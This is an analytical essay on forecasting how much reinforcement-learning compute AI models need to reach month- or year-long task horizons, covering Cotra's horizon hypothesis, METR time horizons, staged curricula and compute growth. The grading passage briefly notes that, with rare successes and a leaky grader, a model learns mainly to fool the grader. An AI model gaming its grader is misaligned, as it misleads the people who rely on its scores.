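Cotra writes that the long range starts at 8.8 hours. This appears to be a slip, because she describes three ranges of equal size on a logarithmic scale.

The median horizon rises a thousandfold from each range to the next, and the compute in her rounded figures rises about 3,000-fold. Her estimate therefore shifted by seven orders of magnitude, even with a linear formula. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty for this kind of model.

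She took long horizons seriously because she thought such a model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution shaped that ability in animals over generations that lasted months or years, so training might need data points of similar length.

### Objections and later forecasts

Training usually mixes long and short data points, and a few long ones can account for most of the compute. If 1% of data points last an hour and the rest last a second, the average is 37 seconds, but the hour-long points take 97% of the compute.

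Cotra also tried a mixture with data points of 1 second, 10 seconds, 100 seconds and so on up to 32 years. Each length takes a fixed share of the data left over from the shorter lengths. The average horizon is 4.4 years if that share is 20%, and 15 minutes if it is 80%. The result depends on how far skills from short tasks carry over to long ones, which also determines whether a curriculum works.

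OpenAI's system for the video game Dota shows that training with a short horizon can be enough for a longer task. The system played well after training with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about 20 minutes. Cotra explains that the system's very strong fast-paced combat made up for its mediocre strategy.

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* objects that a task's horizon seems quite hard to measure accurately, and that probably only a handful of organisations could do it. Running a company seems to have feedback loops of months or years, but someone learning to run one probably gets much of the useful feedback sooner. Curricula and practice on related tasks also reduce the number of long data points a model needs, so multiplying by the full length of the task overestimates the compute. The author tentatively concludes that the hypothesis can't provide usable numerical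 forecasts.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved towards shorter horizons. She wrote that automating most machine-learning research might be enough to transform the economy, even if the models learned new skills inefficiently. She also gave more weight to the possibility that total training compute would be close to that of a much larger language model, with RL needing orders of magnitude less data than pre-training. Partly for this reason, she raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. But she had not seen much evidence that training a model to learn long, complex skills now took less compute.

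Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that the choice of horizon made little difference to Cotra's overall forecast. Her highest and lowest estimates roughly cancelled out, and keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. Her forecast of algorithmic progress caused a much larger error. She expected effective compute, the amount of compute adjusted for how efficiently it is used, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year.

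An error about horizon also matters less when compute grows faster. A 3,000-fold difference in compute takes about six years to close if compute grows 3.6-fold a year, but less than three and a half years if it grows 10.7-fold a year.

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), two later forecasting models, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, kept Cotra's method of estimating the compute requirement and added the effect of AI on AI research. Other forecasters don't estimate a compute requirement. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* extrapolates METR's time horizons over calendar time and asks experts what horizon a model would need to match the best human programmers. One expert's 80% interval ran from 16 hours to 4,000 hours (two work-years).

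### From 16 hours to a work-year

A time horizon of 16 hours, METR's lower bound for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, is a convenient starting point for a projection. A work-month of 167 hours is 10.4 times as long, and a work-year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long. Under a power law with exponent γ, compute rises by factors of 10.4^γ and 125^γ, respectively.

| Source of the exponent | γ | 16 to 167 hours | 16 to 2,000 hours |
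|---|---|---|---|
| Linear growth | 1 | × 10 | × 125 |
| Puzzles with "and", curriculum, in RL steps | 1.33 | × 23 | × 600 |
| Puzzles with "for all", even mix of depths, in RL steps | 2.6 | × 450 | × 280,000 |
| Same puzzles and mix, in FLOPs | 3.12 | × 1,500 | × 3.5 million |

As the last row shows, using an exponent measured in RL steps as if it applied to compute is optimistic.

A bigger problem is that all the puzzle exponents describe how compute grows in small models as proof depth doubles a few times. No experiment has shown that they hold when task length is measured in human hours. If people could do much of a long project in parallel, the number of dependent steps might grow only with the square root of the hours. An exponent of 2.6 for depth would then be 1.3 for hours.

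The number of hours a task takes may not track its difficulty at all. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* notes that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to cross the Northwest Passage, and asks whether Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard in any coherent sense.

A developer could also train the 16-hour model directly on month-long or year-long tasks. The model's initial success rate would depend on how success falls with task length. The table extends three of the curves that researchers have fitted to METR's data, using typical parameter values for the Weibull and log-odds curves.

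| Curve | Success at 167 hours | Success at 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 4 × 10^37 |
| Weibull curve, k = 0.6 | 1 in 17 | 1 in 280,000 |
| METR's log-odds curve, β = 1 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 126 |

All three curves give 50% at 16 hours, and METR has too few long tasks to tell them apart at these lengths. Direct training on year-long tasks is infeasible under the half-life model. Under METR's curve, a few hundred attempts would normally produce a success, although that is based on an average success rate, and there could be some tasks that the model always fails.

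Whether compute grows exponentially with task length matters much more for a work-year task than for a work-month task. Under the half-life model, the expected compute for one success at a work-month, including the longer episodes, is about 7,000 times what it is at 16 hours. A power law with γ = 3.8 would give a similar increase. At a work-year, the half-life model gives a factor of about 3 × 10^39, far more than any plausible power law would give.

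### Training in stages

Developers can avoid very low starting success rates by lengthening the tasks gradually. For example, they could train the 16-hour model on 32-hour tasks until it succeeds half the time, then on 64-hour tasks, and so on. Seven doublings would take the horizon to 2,048 hours, slightly more than a work-year.

Under the half-life model, doubling the task length squares the success rate, so a model that has reached 50% at one length starts the next stage at 25%. If that rate held for every task, 90% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success, and the success rate during training would never be as low as 1 in 10^37.

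The total compute depends on how many episodes each stage takes. Suppose every stage takes N episodes, and compute per episode is proportional to task length. The total, in hours of human work attempted, is

N × (32 + 64 + 128 + ... + 2,048) = 4,064 × N

The last stage takes 2,048 × N, and the whole sequence takes about twice that. Doubling the final horizon roughly doubles the total, so compute grows linearly with the horizon.

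If the number of episodes rises in proportion to task length, compute grows with the square of task length, and each stage takes four times as much compute as the previous one. The total compute is about 1.33 times that of the last stage. The table sets the compute for the first stage to 1 in both cases.

| Task length in stage | Compute, fixed number of episodes | Compute, episodes proportional to length |
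|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 1 | 1 |
| 64 hours | 2 | 4 |
| 128 hours | 4 | 16 |
| 256 hours | 8 | 64 |
| 512 hours | 16 | 256 |
| 1,024 hours | 32 | 1,024 |
| 2,048 hours | 64 | 4,096 |
| Total | 127 | 5,461 |

More generally, if each stage takes r times as many episodes as the one before, compute follows a power law with

γ = 1 + log₂(r)

With r = 4, for example, γ is 3. Compute would grow exponentially with the horizon only if r kept rising from stage to stage.

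Each stage could plausibly need the same number of episodes, because each takes the model from a 25% success rate to 50%, so a pass-or-fail result carries about as much information at 2,048 hours as at 32. But each stage has to halve the model's hourly failure rate, which over seven stages means going from one failure in about 23 hours of work to one in about 3,000. As tasks get longer, each episode's score also covers more actions, which makes it harder to tell which of them caused a failure. The curriculum theorem also requires batches that grow with the horizon. It is therefore safer to assume that compute grows quadratically with task length than linearly, and even that leaves out any extra updates the later stages might need.

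The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative guesses that o3 uses a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour and a half, which gives a rough idea of the absolute amounts. At that rate, and with 10,000 episodes in the first stage, the seven stages would take about 27 trillion tokens if the number of episodes stayed fixed and about 1,200 trillion if it rose with task length.

### Tasks, grading and calendar time

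The staged plan needs tasks at every length. With eight attempts at each task, 10,000 episodes use 1,250 tasks. If people had to complete each 2,048-hour task once to provide a reference solution, the last stage would take about 1,280 work-years of labour. A developer with unlimited compute would still have to pay for that labour or find finished projects with usable tests.

Long tasks may need fewer examples than short ones if the skill they add is simple. Cotra gives the example of a simulated body with many joints that earns a reward only by moving left for 10,000 steps. It needs many episodes to learn to move, though these can be short, and only a few very long ones to learn which way to go.

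Reliable grading matters most when successes are rare. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts. About 3% of rewards go to failures if the model succeeds 25% of the time, but 93% do if it succeeds once in 1,400 attempts, and the model then learns mainly how to fool the grader. Starting each stage of training near a 25% success rate therefore makes imperfect graders much more usable, but a year-long project may still have flaws that no automatic test detects.

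Models already do much better on work that is easy to check. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that their 50% time horizon on such software tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's suite. Redwood had expected a factor of about four. The gap suggests that grading limits progress, though it may also reflect the kind of work involved. A commenter on the piece argues that some of this work, such as searching for security flaws, is easy to divide among many people. In that case, its real horizon might be a few days or a week instead of months, and training on it would give a model less practice at long chains of dependent decisions than the human hours suggest.

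The skill gained in each stage also has to carry over to the next. The half-life model assumes that a 64-hour task is more of the same work as a 32-hour task. In the experiment with data tables, a model trained on four-step tasks completed a quarter of the eight-step tasks, the same rate the staged plan assumes, but none of the sixteen-step tasks. If tasks beyond some length require something new, such as learning an unfamiliar field during the project, the starting success rate could be far below 25%.

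Calendar time is a separate limit. With more computers, a developer can run more episodes at once, but each long episode still takes time to finish, and the next update has to wait for the results. The table shows how long 100 consecutive updates would take if models worked around the clock and every update waited for complete episodes.

| Model's speed compared with a person | 167-hour tasks | 2,048-hour tasks |
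|---|---|---|
| Same speed | 1.9 years | 23 years |
| 10 times faster | 10 weeks | 2.3 years |
| 100 times faster | 1 week | 12 weeks |

The number of updates may be larger than the table assumes. Cotra told Filan that training on 100 million data points often works well with 100,000 of them in parallel. That still leaves 1,000 consecutive updates, which would make every time in the table ten times longer. She thought that models trained with very long horizons would need to produce thousands of outputs per second, so that years of subjective experience took only hours.

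Developers could start new episodes before the old ones finish, but the model would then learn from attempts by an outdated version of itself. They could also grade unfinished work, as Liu and colleagues did with reproductions of research papers. Neither approach helps when the task has to wait for something outside the computer, such as a laboratory experiment or customers' reactions. Cotra points out that the model doesn't have to run while it waits for the results of its actions, which saves compute, though the task still takes just as long.

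AI Futures Project illustrates two of these shortages with video games. Developers can't train a model by having it finish a billion games, partly because a billion games don't exist and playing them, at ten hours each, would take ten billion hours.

### How long the compute would take

Astral Codex Ten gives estimates of recent growth that John Crox took from Epoch AI's data. Compute for frontier training grows about 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms make it about 3.0 times as effective each year, so effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year. The table shows how many years the projected increases would take at those rates and at an illustrative slower rate of twofold a year.

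| Target and exponent | Increase in compute | At 2-fold a year | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month, γ = 1.33 | × 23 | 4.5 years | 2.4 years | 1.3 years |
| Work-year, γ = 1.33 | × 600 | 9.2 years | 5.0 years | 2.7 years |
| Work-month, γ = 2.6 | × 450 | 8.8 years | 4.8 years | 2.6 years |
| Work-year, γ = 2.6 | × 280,000 | 18 years | 9.8 years | 5.3 years |

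Under the half-life model, if compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it would take about 71 years to reach the amount needed for even one success at a year-long task without stages.

The last column assumes that RL becomes more efficient at the same rate as AI training in general, which the estimate doesn't establish. It could also count the same improvement twice, since a better curriculum might both lower γ and raise efficiency.

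RL compute can grow faster than total training compute for a while by taking a larger share of it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pre-training. Starting from that ratio, raising RL to half of an unchanged total would multiply RL compute by about 14, equivalent to two years of growth at 3.6-fold a year. The gain couldn't be repeated, because increasing RL's share from 50% could at most double its compute.

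Kourabi and Patel report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) that developers are concentrating on scaling RL. Some may already have used up most of the one-time gain. Cursor, which makes programming tools, said its Composer 1.5 model used more compute for RL than its base model had used for pre-training, according to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied. This doesn't show how leading developers divide the compute for their largest models. Much of their compute goes into experiments, and in *R&D vs training compute*, Epoch AI could compare spending on research with spending on final training runs at only three companies.

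Compute growth may also slow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their compute faster than the world's total supply has grown because others own most AI compute. Within a few years the two companies may hold a much larger share, and their growth would then depend more on how fast the industry can produce compute. Annual investment is already approaching $1 trillion, so Epoch AI expects speeding up production to require dramatic economic changes.

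Falling prices offset some of this. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. But part of the saving comes from small models that imitate larger ones, which doesn't help a developer training the first model to reach a new horizon.

### Fast and slow forecasts

Forecasts still differ widely. According to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei considers genius-level AI almost certain within five years, while many people known for expecting slow progress now say 10 or 20 years.

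AI Futures Project made its forecast when the best model had an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes. Its forecasters' median dates for an AI that codes as well as the best people ranged from October 2027 to January 2032. The group assigned some probability to horizons growing faster than exponentially, because people manage long projects with a limited set of skills, such as planning and dividing work into smaller goals. A model might need many new skills to progress from one-second tasks to day-long ones, but few to progress from year-long tasks to century-long ones. If so, the compute needed for each doubling of the horizon would eventually stop rising so quickly, and a single exponent would overestimate it.

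The trend has beaten some forecasts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster recalls predicting a 50% time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released early that year, was already about 12 hours. The forecaster adds that METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people would take on them.

If horizons keep doubling every four months and the only cause is training compute growing 3.6-fold a year, γ would have to be about 0.6, lower than any exponent in the puzzle experiments. With effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, γ would have to be about 1.1, close to the linear version of the staged plan. Anyone who expects this pace to continue therefore has to expect skills from shorter tasks to transfer with little extra compute, methods to improve rapidly, RL to receive a growing share of compute, or some combination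 of these.

Redwood Research has come to expect faster progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), it extrapolated that horizons would double every 170 days and that models would reach 80% success on month-long tasks in about four years. It had little confidence in that date because compute growth would probably be slowing by then, while horizons might start to grow faster than exponentially. In 2026, it expected faster progress that year than in 2025, partly because models had become more useful for AI research.

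Ord expects RL to contribute less. He argues that most future gains from RL will require models to use orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens per task, which raises the cost of each use. Epoch AI expects higher returns from RL than Ord does, but its analysis of compute supply gives a separate reason to expect a slowdown.

Forecasters also disagree about how long a horizon is enough. METR chose a work-month as a milestone, partly because new employees start to be productive after about that long. One of AI Futures Project's forecasters allowed for a required horizon of up to 1,200 years on METR's scale, because METR's tasks might be much easier than real work of the same length. Even raising the requirement from a work-month to a work-year multiplies the compute needed by about 27 if γ = 1.33 and by about 640 if γ = 2.6. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, that adds between two and a half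 and five years.
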